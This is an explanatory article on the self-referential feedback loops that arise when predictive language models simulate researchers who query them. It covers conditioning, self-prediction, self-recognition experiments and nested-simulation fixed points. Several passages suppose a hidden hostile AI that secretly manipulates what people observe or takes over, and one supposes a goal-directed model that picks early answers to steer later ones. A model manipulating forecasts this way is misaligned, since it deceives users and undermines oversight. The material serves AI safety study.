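# Feedback loops when generative models simulate the people who use them

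## Asking a model to simulate its own users

A generative model represents a probability distribution over text, images or other data, and a user can draw samples from it. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are a familiar example. Given the start of a research paper, a language model can forecast what the researcher would write by producing a likely continuation. This is harder if the researcher also uses language models, because the forecast then has to account for what the researcher asks a model and what the model outputs. That model may be the same one making the forecast, in which case its output depends on its own output.

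AI safety researchers described this loop in 2022 while working out how to get research help from language models much stronger than the ones they had, so most of the argument concerns hypothetical systems.

### Prediction and conditioning

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give higher probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained model as a predictor, meaning a model that forecasts what someone would observe, rather than only a model of how text looks. It compares the training data to a picture taken by a camera. The camera stands for everything that decides which parts of the world get recorded: what people write down, what reaches the internet, and what the developers' filters let through. A model that forecast the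 picture very well would need some internal representation of the world behind it.

Conditioning means restricting the model's distribution to the cases in which a stated observation holds. The usual way to do it is to put the observation in the prompt. In symbols,

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt).

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small example on a version of GPT-3.5. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model wrote a text whose first sentence denied that any single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that heading would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed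 to present a full solution. The three extra words had ruled out most of the articles that avoid the question, but the model had still not produced a solution.

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) has a prompt in which a character, Alice, introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher. Either a brilliant researcher or a confused person with a high opinion of herself might write that. Jermyn then adds the observation that Alice has proved 132 mathematical theorems, and includes the proofs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of Alices are confused and the rest are brilliant, and that 1 per cent of the confused ones and 50 per cent of the brilliant ones could supply the proofs. Confused Alices with proofs then have weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and brilliant ones 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the observation lowers the chance that Alice is confused from 90 per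 cent to about 15 per cent.

The user can condition a model only on observations. If a prompt states that newspapers report a solution to alignment, a world in which the newspapers are wrong fits the prompt just as well as one in which they are right. An observation also changes what is probable about the past as well as the future. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely there yesterday. So when a prompt describes an unusual event, the model fills in the history most likely to have led to it, which the user may not have considered.

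### The proposal to simulate researchers

If a model can forecast documents, a user might ask it for documents that nobody has written yet. Jermyn's boldest prompt describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, legally controls chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2 per cent of its GDP on alignment. These policies last two thousand years. In the year 4000 researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and people spend another century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook should begin.

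That is a demanding task for a model, and Jermyn soon proposed a more modest version. Users would ask for a copy of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish, as it would look in five years. They could steer the simulated researchers towards the questions that the users thought most important, or request a post in which a well-known researcher explains what he wishes people had worked on five years earlier. Jermyn kept the period short because a more distant future is more likely to contain a powerful, hostile AI that secretly arranges what people in the predicted world observe.

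The approach was attractive because the work would come from simulated humans. Hubinger and colleagues regard asking for the output of a future AI system as highly unsafe, since nobody knows what that system would want, whereas human researchers are a fairly well-understood source of text. Arun Jose also argued in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) that a generative model ranks outcomes by probability, so a prompt about someone who wants a lot of paperclips yields a person who buys them from a shop.

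Jose, writing as Jozdien, published an essay on predictions that affect their own truth on 18 July 2022, within minutes of one by Johannes Treutlein on the same subject. Jermyn's modest version followed three days later and tied the problem to simulated people who query the model. Jose credited the underlying strategy to Janus, who wrote *Simulators* (2022) under that pseudonym at the AI safety company Conjecture. That essay describes GPT as a simulator and the characters in its text as things it simulates. In September, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) assessed the plan as a way to speed up alignment research, and in January 2023 Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and two co-authors gathered the arguments into one long paper. These writers formed a small circle, and Hubinger prompted, supervised or co-wrote much of the work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement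 among people working independently would be.

### How the loop arises

Take the five-year version of the proposal.

1. The real researchers plan to query a strong model for help with their research. They have said so in public, in the sort of text from which models learn.
2. An accurate forecast of their next five years includes that plan. At some point in the simulated period, the simulated researchers query the model too.
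3. What they write afterwards depends on the answer they receive, so the predictor has to supply that answer.
4. If the simulated model is the same as the predictor, or a close copy, the accurate thing to supply is whatever the predictor itself would output for that query.
5. The simulated researchers want what the real ones wanted, namely research from a few years further on. Their query is about people who will also query the model, and the reasoning returns to step 2, one level down.

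This can happen even if the prompt does not mention a model. Jermyn noted that keeping the model's own output out of the prompt is not enough, because the people the prompt describes may query the model as part of their ordinary behaviour.

Step 3 matters more than it seems to. Simulated researchers who use the model only to tidy their grammar would write much the same paper whatever it answered, so a rough guess at its answer would be enough. The feedback loop gets stronger as the content of the research depends more on the model's answers, and the proposal was meant to create that dependence.

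The two-thousand-year prompt seems to avoid this problem, since its world has no computers that could run such a model. A commenter on Jermyn's first post objected that the simulated researchers are counterfactual copies of the real ones and will probably want simulations of their own. Jermyn answered that a world that outlawed simulation might have a powerful religion that distrusted computers, which would be odd but wouldn't prevent good research. The commenter replied that a more likely explanation for such an odd world is that an AI has already taken it over. Jermyn asked for reasons, but by 21 July he was giving much the same warning himself. He argued that researchers who never query generative models are so improbable that conditioning on them raises the odds of a hidden hostile AI.

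If the argument holds, the loop has three effects. The model's output can become self-referential, so that almost any continuation would count as a correct prediction. If the model resolves the loop by searching for a fixed point (a prediction that stays correct once people know it), it may favour simple or predictable outcomes over ones people want. Observations about who queries the model, or whether anyone does, can also distort its inferences about the rest of the world.

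### Recursive and sequential use

Jermyn distinguished two ways of using a model repeatedly. In recursive use, the simulated people themselves query the model, or a close copy of it, inside the simulation. In sequential use, a real person reads one answer and then writes the next query. He thought only recursive use creates the problem, because the model then has to work out its own answer as part of what it is predicting. In sequential use, the earlier answer is already written when the next query begins, so the model can treat it like any other text. His own plan relied on this distinction. Users would collect many five-year forecasts, read what the simulated researchers regretted, and choose their next questions accordingly.

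A feedback loop can arise even when nobody inside the simulation queries the model. Jose gives the example of a user who asks the model what the user will say in response to its output. The correct answer depends on what the model answers. The same is true of a question about a stock price when the person asking will trade on the reply. The problem seems to arise when the predicted events come after an answer that the model has yet to give, since that answer can influence them through a real reader as easily as through a simulated one. Asking questions in sequence avoids the loop when they concern things that the next answer cannot affect. A forecast of the next five years of research does not meet this condition if the people about to read it will do that research.

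Hubinger and colleagues add two concerns about feeding answers back into the model. The first is that a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than after a year of work, and each further round makes the situation stranger, until an AI becomes the best explanation for the research. Jermyn had also noticed this problem and warned against repeatedly importing research from the future into the present. The second is that a model with something like goals of its own might choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Neither concern applies when a person reads several separate forecasts and thinks about them, so Hubinger and colleagues favour parallel runs.

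### Whether the model predicts the future at all

The construction assumes a predictor that models both the world and the style of internet text. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and list other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a system that imitates one author at a time. They argue that a model of the author alone would predict text badly, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They concede that a model would probably represent distant matters in less detail than the author's immediate situation.

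Another reader of Jermyn's first post found the idealisation far-fetched, arguing that good prediction often doesn't need simulation. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system for protein structures, predicts the folded shape directly without simulating the folding. Jermyn replied that he used "simulation" loosely, for a model whose predictions look as if they came from one. This looser sense is enough for the feedback loop, because the forecast must reflect what the simulated researchers would have learned from the model, but the predictor need not run a copy of itself. A model of style alone might write a plausible paper from 2030, including thanks to an AI assistant, without representing anything the assistant contributed.

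A more practical objection from the early discussions is that the internet has no text from the future, but plenty by people pretending to write from it, including essays, jokes and a writing game that asks for encyclopedia articles from future years. A model that continues a document headed "2050" in the most probable way should therefore produce more pretend future writing. Treutlein agreed that prompts alone would probably not extract a textbook from the future.

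The limited evidence available in 2023 mostly supported the objection. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date. They also had a version of the model judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But the results were inconsistent. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it did not reject a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believed that the model treated text about the future as fiction. These were informal checks on models from 2022, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

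They also proposed two remedies. Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Or they could label every training document with its true date and web address, and users could then condition the model on a label with a future date. Training in date order mainly gives the model practice at short forecasts, since the next document usually follows soon after the last. Labels work only if the model has learned to rely on them.

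Either remedy would make the proposal more useful but also strengthen the loop. Someone writing a fake 2030 paper today has never used the models of 2030, while someone writing a real one has had years to consult them. Simulating only the present avoids the loop only partly, because people today also query models, and Hubinger and colleagues expected that training data already contained text influenced by earlier predictors.

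## When a model predicts its own output

Self-reference can arise without simulated researchers. If the training data contains text from earlier predictors, a model may infer that a predictor wrote the passage it is continuing, and even that it wrote the passage itself.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model could come to predict its own output. The model might continue text that it generated and have enough information to identify it as its own. Or it might start from text of unknown origin and infer that it is a likely author. In ordinary use, a language model often continues its own text, because it produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and the software adds each token to the input before the model produces the next. Three paragraphs into an answer, most of the input may be the model's own writing.

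### Why any continuation would count as correct

Suppose first that a human wrote the text. The author has probability p(x) of continuing with x, and the model gives that continuation probability q(x). The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. On average it comes to

H(p) + D(p, q).

H(p), the entropy of the author's distribution, measures how unpredictable the author is, and no model can reduce it. D(p, q) is the extra loss from getting the author wrong. It is zero only when q equals p, so there is a single most accurate forecast.

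If the author is the model itself, then p equals q for any q, so D(q, q) is always zero and every prediction is a fixed point. For example, a model that was certain it would continue a physics paper with a soup recipe would be right. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to guarantee anything about what such a model would do. The only part of the penalty left is H(q), which is lowest when the output is completely predictable, such as one word repeated for ever.

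The argument needs the model to be certain, or nearly so. Say it gives weight w to its own authorship and the remaining weight to a human author. A consistent forecast then satisfies

q = wq + (1 − w)p,

and for any w below 1 the only solution is q = p. Even a small chance of a human author restores the old constraint, at least for a model that calculates perfectly. A model that makes a small error e on the right-hand side ends up with q = p + e/(1 − w). If a human would write "yes" 70 per cent of the time and w is 0.99, an error of a tenth of a percentage point moves the forecast to 80 per cent. The constraint weakens long before it disappears.

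A real network computes its output from its weights rather than by solving this equation, and developers have trained those weights mostly on text by other authors. The prediction objective would therefore allow strange output without making it inevitable. The output would depend on how the model generalises from its training to text it treats as its own.

### Mistaking the input for a prompt

Under the research proposal, users would put invented observations in their prompts, such as a newspaper report that someone has solved alignment. Such a report is more likely to be something a user typed to get a forecast than real news, especially if the training data includes examples of prompts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might therefore treat the report as part of a prompt and predict what the user would have typed next, extending the prompt instead of answering it.

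The model's prediction can still be accurate or inaccurate in this case, because people do write prompts and some continuations of a prompt are likelier than others. But an accurate prediction is still useless. Even a model that faithfully predicts internet text might produce one, by treating the passage as part of a published collection of prompts.

Chat systems mark whose turn it is, which should make the confusion less likely. But if a chat model keeps generating past the end of its own turn, the most probable next text is a message from the user. If the model writes that message and the software doesn't cut it off, it will look like a real message in the conversation. The model could then treat its own output as evidence of what the user wants, and answer the message or, if it has the tools, carry out its instructions.

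### Auto-suggestive delusions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses a general form of that mistake, which Ortega and colleagues called auto-suggestive delusion in 2021. A model learns from the actions of an expert who has information the model lacks. When the model later imitates the expert, it treats its own actions as evidence of that information.

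Their example is a stock trader who can always tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The two are equally likely. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and makes a profit every time. The training data records the trades and the profits, but not what the trader knew. From these records a model correctly learns that

P(buy) = 1/2 and P(profit | buy) = P(profit | sell) = 1.

Now the model imitates the trader. It has no information about where the price is going, so it chooses "buy" at random half the time. Once "buy" is in its input, it predicts a profit with certainty, because the real trader bought only when the price was about to rise. But the model's own purchases are random, so half of them will lose money.

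Language models can make the same mistake with facts. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs the guess "Maxwell". It then generates the next words from text that includes Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model continues as if the guess were true and bases further claims on it.

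This is close to the opposite of the self-prediction problem. The model errs because it doesn't account for having produced the word itself. If it properly considered that "buy" was its own random choice, it would correctly predict a 50% chance of profit. So knowing who wrote the text can improve a forecast about the outside world, even though it gives the model nothing fixed on which to base a forecast of its own next words.

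Douglas and colleagues also study a related failure in which the model misjudges its own future actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model trained on random players and asked to imitate a winner will open with a diamond only one time in three, since most random players who opened with a diamond lost. It opens as if a random player would finish the game, even though the model itself, still imitating a winner, would always follow a diamond with two more.

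More data of the same kind fixes neither failure, because the model already predicts its training data perfectly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions fixes both. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. They also report that small models playing simple games made fewer such errors after retraining. Retraining depends on the outside world supplying the results of the model's actions. It helps the stock trader because the new records include real losses.

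### Recognising text and producing it

A model can only be misled by its own authorship if it can detect that it wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model's ability to produce realistic text with its ability to tell that text from real text. The problem doesn't arise if the model is better at producing realistic text, but it may notice its own writing if it is better at telling the two apart.

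Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising a fake is easier than writing a convincing one, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the factors. Anyone can check two candidates by multiplying them, but finding the factors is far beyond known methods on ordinary computers. So if a document is supposed to contain the factors, a model could recognise its own attempt as a fake without being able to write a better one. They allow that the opposite may hold for some classes of problem.

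The example proves that a gap is possible, but it gives little indication of how often one matters. Few documents contain the factors of a huge number. A model would also have to do the multiplication while reading, which is hard for a system that is only predicting the next word. And a failed check shows only that the text is fake, not who faked it.

A pure predictor has a more general difficulty in telling whether it wrote a passage. The evidence that a passage x gives about its author is the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model would write it and p(x) is the probability that a human would. A pure predictor's q is its best estimate of p, so it estimates the ratio as 1 and the passage gives it no evidence about who wrote it. To recognise its own text, the model needs some knowledge of human writing that it doesn't use when it writes. Factoring could cause this, but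 post-training is a much more common cause. In post-training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a check, intentionally moving its output away from typical human writing.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could prevent a strong model from detecting that it wrote its input. They are more hopeful about how the model generalises. Ideally, it would predict what would follow if the text appeared on the internet, regardless of where the text came from. They think a model might well learn to do this, but they are uncertain. Predicting this way would restore the constraint on accuracy, but it would not fix the Maxwell error. A web page that names Maxwell as the author is decent evidence that he is, and a model that ignores the origin of its text will treat its own guess as equally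 good evidence.

They also reply that this isn't specifically a safety problem. Customers have no use for a model that only predicts what it is about to say, or for one that writes longer prompts, so companies will have to fix both problems if they want a product. This looks right for the crude failures. Chat assistants routinely write long answers with their own words in the input, and the answers don't generally turn into arbitrary text. Post-training probably helps too, since it scores the output against a standard outside the model.

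The reply is weaker for the plan to simulate researchers. Commercial pressure removes errors that customers can see, such as tax advice that turns into nonsense. A forecast of research five years ahead is much harder to check, and a fluent continuation that the model had settled on could look just like an accurate one. Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect commercial pressure to solve two related problems: a model that starts predicting AI systems in general, and a model that takes account of how its predictions affect the world.

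### Do models recognise their own text?

The early evidence was a single sample. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article titled "The future of AI", always taking the most probable next token. When they then prompted it for the article's author, it produced "an AI writer". When they gave it the same prompt directly after the title, with no article, it produced "Sophia". They suggest that the model had detected the machine-like quality of its own prose.

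They also give several reasons for caution. Developers had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to mention AI. A question about authorship at the end of an article may also suggest a machine author. They got the same result when they repeated the test the same day, but later attempts produced different text. In any case, "an AI writer" is a much weaker conclusion than "this model". A model that attributes its text to an AI writer can still be right or wrong, because there are facts about what AI writers in general produce.

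Later experiments test recognition directly. A model has no memory of what it wrote in other conversations, so it has to infer authorship from the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities, uses a common design with 600 questions. The model continues a 128-character opening, and the experimenters pair its version with the human original. The model must then identify which one it wrote, a task on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

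Results from 2024 on whether models can recognise their own text were mixed. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to do so, while Davidson and colleagues found that models picked whichever answer seemed best. Laine and colleagues got results clearly above chance for only some models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites Ackerman and a co-author, who found that the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded at several such tasks, while the version without post-training did poorly.

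*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative result. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Every model then tried to name the author of every text from a list of the ten. The models were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10. At least 94 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

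Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written the text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 per cent on texts of about 500. Some models almost never said they had written a text, while GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of them.

The models' explanations suggest that the test measured more than recognition. In one, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty would be unwise. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as a candidate on the ground that OpenAI had not released it yet. A model might detect something familiar in a passage and still answer "no" for reasons like these.

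*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a very different result for the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. G. asked the model whether it had written various one-sentence summaries of news articles. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. However, it claimed summaries by the version without post-training about as readily as its own. It also claimed text it had written in the character of a librarian (0.89) far more often than text it had written as a pirate (0.05). The study used only about 30 summaries per condition.

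These results conflict less than they appear to. The Llama model seems to recognise text that sounds like its usual assistant character, and a human journalist doesn't sound like that. The candidates in the experiment by Bai and colleagues were all AI models, mostly assistants with a similar manner, and were much harder to separate. A model that detects an assistant's style has evidence that a machine wrote the text, but this falls well short of the near-certainty about its own authorship that would undo the constraint on accuracy.

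Low surprise isn't a reliable sign that a model is reading its own text, either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of 8,192 news articles with human ones. For one small model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to be more predictable than its own.

### Recognition in the middle of an answer

The original worry was about a model partway through its own answer, and asking a model about a stray passage doesn't test that case. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied it by measuring how sure models are about the next token. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by that model and some by the others. Each model was most confident when continuing its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. At about 70 billion, next-token entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower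 on a model's own answers, which is equivalent to choosing from roughly 10 to 33 per cent fewer options.

The version of Llama 3.1 without post-training showed no such gap, as we would expect from the ratio argument. G. and Lindsey also followed a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through its training. The gap first appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, and only in text marked as the assistant's. After training on preferences between answers, it appeared in other positions too.

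It is less clear whether this should be called "recognition". The same experiments suggest that a model becomes more confident in its predictions after unsurprising input, and a model's own words are usually unsurprising to it. Its confidence could therefore rise without it representing anything about who wrote the text.

Another of their tests is harder to explain that way. The experimenters asked the Llama chat model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer for it with the words "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had begun its answer. Across five topics, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had. Next they replaced its internal record of the question with one from a prompt that had asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to compare the written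 answer with a plan it formed while reading the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Lindsey, proposes a similar explanation.

A model has this kind of plan while writing an answer, but not when it reads its old text in a new conversation, so a model that fails to recognize its old text may still recognize its output as it writes. The plan also gives the model something definite to continue with. In theory, any topic would be a correct prediction of its own output, but the chat model had usually settled on one before it started writing. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the strongest available and that their prompts were simple.

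### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

A model that learns to forecast itself uses the same weights to make the forecast and to produce the behaviour, so training can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that untrained self-knowledge was poor, then measured this effect.

Researchers compared the behaviour of models from six companies and research groups on nine tests with the models' own forecasts. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Forecasts based on a general description of the situation had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The correlation was higher when the same model made forecasts about capable AI agents in general (0.28), and higher still when other models' forecasts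 about themselves were averaged (0.35). The forecasts seemed to reflect some general information about AI assistants but very little that was specific to the model making them.

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about behaviour. Before and after training, they measured each model's bias towards "yes", which is how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. They also compared each tuned model's forecasts with both its new behaviour and the old behaviour it had trained on.

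| Model | Forecast of own behaviour before training | Forecast of new behaviour after training | Forecast of old behaviour after training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations across 40 question categories left out of training. The last column shows how far the bias shifted, which was about 27 percentage points for Llama and about 4 for DeepSeek.

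All four models became better at predicting themselves, but their behaviour also changed. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train on that, but the next round might change it again. The process settles only when a model trained on a record of some behaviour then behaves in the way recorded. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round and judged that Gemma had nearly reached that point.

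Their explanation of the differences between models is less convincing. They argue that after a larger shift, the tuned model still predicts its old behaviour, and they give Llama as the example, but Llama predicted its new behaviour considerably better than its old behaviour. Only Qwen was clearly better at predicting its old behaviour. DeepSeek changed least, yet its predictions had the lowest correlation with the behaviour it had trained on. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama's new behaviour was measured on a smaller sample of questions. Fine-tuning on almost anything can also shift a model's answers, so the figures don't show that training a model to predict itself has a special effect.

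A second kind of training was closer to what the loop requires. Given one prompt, the model predicted a feature of its own reply, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, against a baseline of 43.2 for always giving the most common answer. Its ability to describe how it tends to behave across many situations hardly changed, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19. A predictor that needs a copy's reply to one query can just answer the query itself. But forecasting five years of research also requires anticipating how the copy will behave in many situations that nobody has written down, and this training barely improved that ability.

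## How a chain of nested simulations can end

When a predictor simulates researchers who query a copy of it, it starts a chain of nested simulations. No computer can run this chain forever. The stopping point barely affects the forecast in some situations but determines it in others.

### The response map

Let q be the probability that the predictor gives to an event, such as a research field adopting a new method within five years. The response map f turns this forecast into the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(q) = q.

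Suppose that nobody in the innermost simulation has the model, and that the event has probability q₀ there. One level up, simulated researchers read a forecast of q₀ and react to it, so the event now has probability q₁ = f(q₀). The researchers above them read a forecast of q₁, and for them the probability is q₂ = f(q₁). Each level applies f once more:

qₙ = f(qₙ₋₁).

A predictor that simulates n levels outputs qₙ. The real researchers read that forecast, which makes the real probability f(qₙ), or qₙ₊₁. The forecast is always one level behind, so it is accurate only if simulating one more level would barely change it.

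If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f must meet the diagonal line where f(q) = q. A forecast of a whole document is a list of probabilities rather than one number, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for any finite set of possible documents. The existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that a chain of simulations ever reaches one.

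### Three worked cases

These cases are illustrations with invented numbers.

**Adoption.** The researchers read one forecast sampled from the model. If it describes the new method catching on, they adopt the method with probability 0.8. If it describes the method failing, they adopt it with probability 0.4, since even a discouraging forecast draws attention to it. Without any forecast the probability is 0.2. The model describes success with probability q, so

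f(q) = 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.4q.

If the chain starts at 0.2, the next levels are 0.48, 0.592 and 0.637, approaching the fixed point at 0.667. If it starts at 0.9, they are 0.76, 0.704 and 0.682, approaching the same point. Each level cuts the remaining distance to 40 per cent, so a chain that starts at 0.2 is within half a percentage point of the fixed point after five levels.

**Agreement.** These researchers are more careful. They sample three forecasts and act on them only if all three agree, and otherwise they sample three more. Three forecasts of success have probability q³ and three of failure (1 − q)³, so the researchers end up adopting the method with probability

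f(q) = q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³).

A starting value of 0.45 now gives 0.35, 0.14 and 0.004 at successive levels, while 0.55 gives 0.65, 0.86 and 0.996. The map has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the one at 0.5 is unstable. After six levels, 0.499 has fallen to about 0.05 and 0.501 has risen to about 0.95.

*Conditioning Generative Models* recommends comparing several samples to check simulated textbooks. But if the simulated researchers also compare samples to check their own forecasts, small differences in the starting point can grow into opposite outcomes.

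**Crowding.** Suppose the event is a research topic becoming overcrowded. Everyone avoids the topic if the forecast describes a crowd and enters it if the forecast describes an empty field, so f(q) = 1 − q. Starting from 0.2, the levels alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. The fixed point is 0.5, but a chain reaches it only by starting there.

The slope of f at a fixed point explains the difference. If the slope is between −1 and 1, forecasts that start near the fixed point move closer to it with each level, and if it is steeper, they move away. The slope is 0.4 in the adoption case and exactly −1 in the crowding case. In the agreement case, it is 3 at the middle fixed point and 0 at the other two. If each reader sees only one sampled forecast of a yes-or-no event, the slope cannot be steeper than 1 in either direction, because f is then a weighted average of two fixed probabilities. The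 agreement case therefore requires people to see several samples or the probability itself.

### A model trained on its own answers

Treutlein gave three small examples in which the repetition comes from training rather than simulation. In one, developers copy a model, have the copy generate a token for a fixed prompt, and train the original model for one step on that token. He suggested that after many rounds the model might become confident in a single token.

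When a model predicts its own output, as it does here, every probability is a fixed point. The model still drifts because each round uses one sampled token instead of the whole distribution. Suppose a token starts with probability 0.3. Each round moves that probability a small fraction of the way towards 1 if the copy produces the token, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 if it doesn't. The average change is zero, but the random steps continue until the probability is very close to 0 or 1. Over many runs, it would end up near 1 about 30 per cent of the time.

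In Treutlein's other examples, the model predicts a number n and the developers then train it to predict n + 1. The predictions climb without limit. If they train it on n + 1 modulo 10, so that 0 follows 9, the predictions may cycle.

No digit is its own successor, but the digits do have a fixed point if the prediction can be random. A model that gives each digit a probability of one tenth is correct, because adding 1 to an evenly random digit leaves it evenly random. The forecast of 0.5 in the crowding case works the same way. The unlimited version has no fixed point even with random predictions, because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many numbers. Treutlein called these training processes unrealistic, but he thought close copies of a model would probably contribute to its training text. Experimenters have since measured the resulting drift in real models.

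### How a predictor might cut the chain short

A predictor cannot run a full copy of itself as part of a forecast. The copy would need all of the predictor's computing power, leaving none for the rest of the simulated world, and it would have to contain another full copy.

A predictor can end the chain by simulating a few levels and stopping. It can also use a simpler copy at each level, until the last one can only guess. It could skip the nested simulation and rely on a prior over what models usually output, just as a novelist can write a scene with a chatbot in it without running one. Or it could look for a fixed point by solving f(q) = q.

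The table applies these methods to the worked cases, with starts of 0.2 for adoption, 0.45 for agreement and 0.2 for crowding.

| Method | Adoption | Agreement | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after three levels | 0.637 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Stop after four levels | 0.655 | under 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Three levels, with inner copies that round to the nearest tenth | 0.64 | 0.5 if 0.45 rounds up, 0 if it rounds down | 0.8 |
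| Assume that models usually answer 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Solve for a fixed point | 0.667 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 |

In the adoption case, a shallow simulation works well. A forecast of 0.637 produces a real probability of 0.655, and rounding has little effect because each level shrinks any error from the level below. In the crowding case, a forecast of 0.8 produces a real probability of 0.2, and a predictor that simulated one more level would make the opposite mistake. In the agreement case, the forecast of 0.004 is almost exactly right once people have read it, but 0.996 would have been just as accurate. The starting estimate of a world without the model, or even the way a crude copy rounds that estimate, determines which of the two forecasts the chain produces.

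The estimate that relies on a prior misses every fixed point here, but it has the advantage of staying close to how models ordinarily behave. Hubinger and colleagues thought such approximations were not necessarily dangerous, but they worried that nobody knows which prior a model would use. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose reports that preliminary tests suggested GPT-3 did something like this, sampling from a prior over how humans react to its output. Jose gives no details of the tests, so this is only weak evidence about one early model.

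Jose also described an intermediate possibility, in which a stronger model draws answers from its prior and keeps only those that would come true once people had read them. He expected this to be nearly as safe as ordinary sampling, provided that self-fulfilling answers weren't too rare. He was more worried about a model that used a separate mechanism to solve for fixed points, because its answers might be unlikely under the prior. When there are several fixed points, as in the agreement case, such a model also needs a way to choose among them.

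### Recursions with a base case

People can also design a recursion to end by itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the best-known example in 2016 in *Humans consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh can put questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. The simulated Hugh can therefore consult another simulated Hugh, and so on. Christiano offered HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, knowing that nobody could build it exactly.

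One reader asked how the recursion could end, given that each simulated Hugh must do whatever the real one does. It doesn't end if Hugh always passes the question on unchanged. Another reader replied that it would end if Hugh answered the questions he could and split the others into easier parts. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see how to prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and send each lemma to a separate copy. The copy that gets A may need three smaller lemmas, and the copy that gets one of those may simply prove it. All the copies follow the same rule but receive different questions. Hugh can also pass down a record of how each question arose, so that a copy can notice that A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

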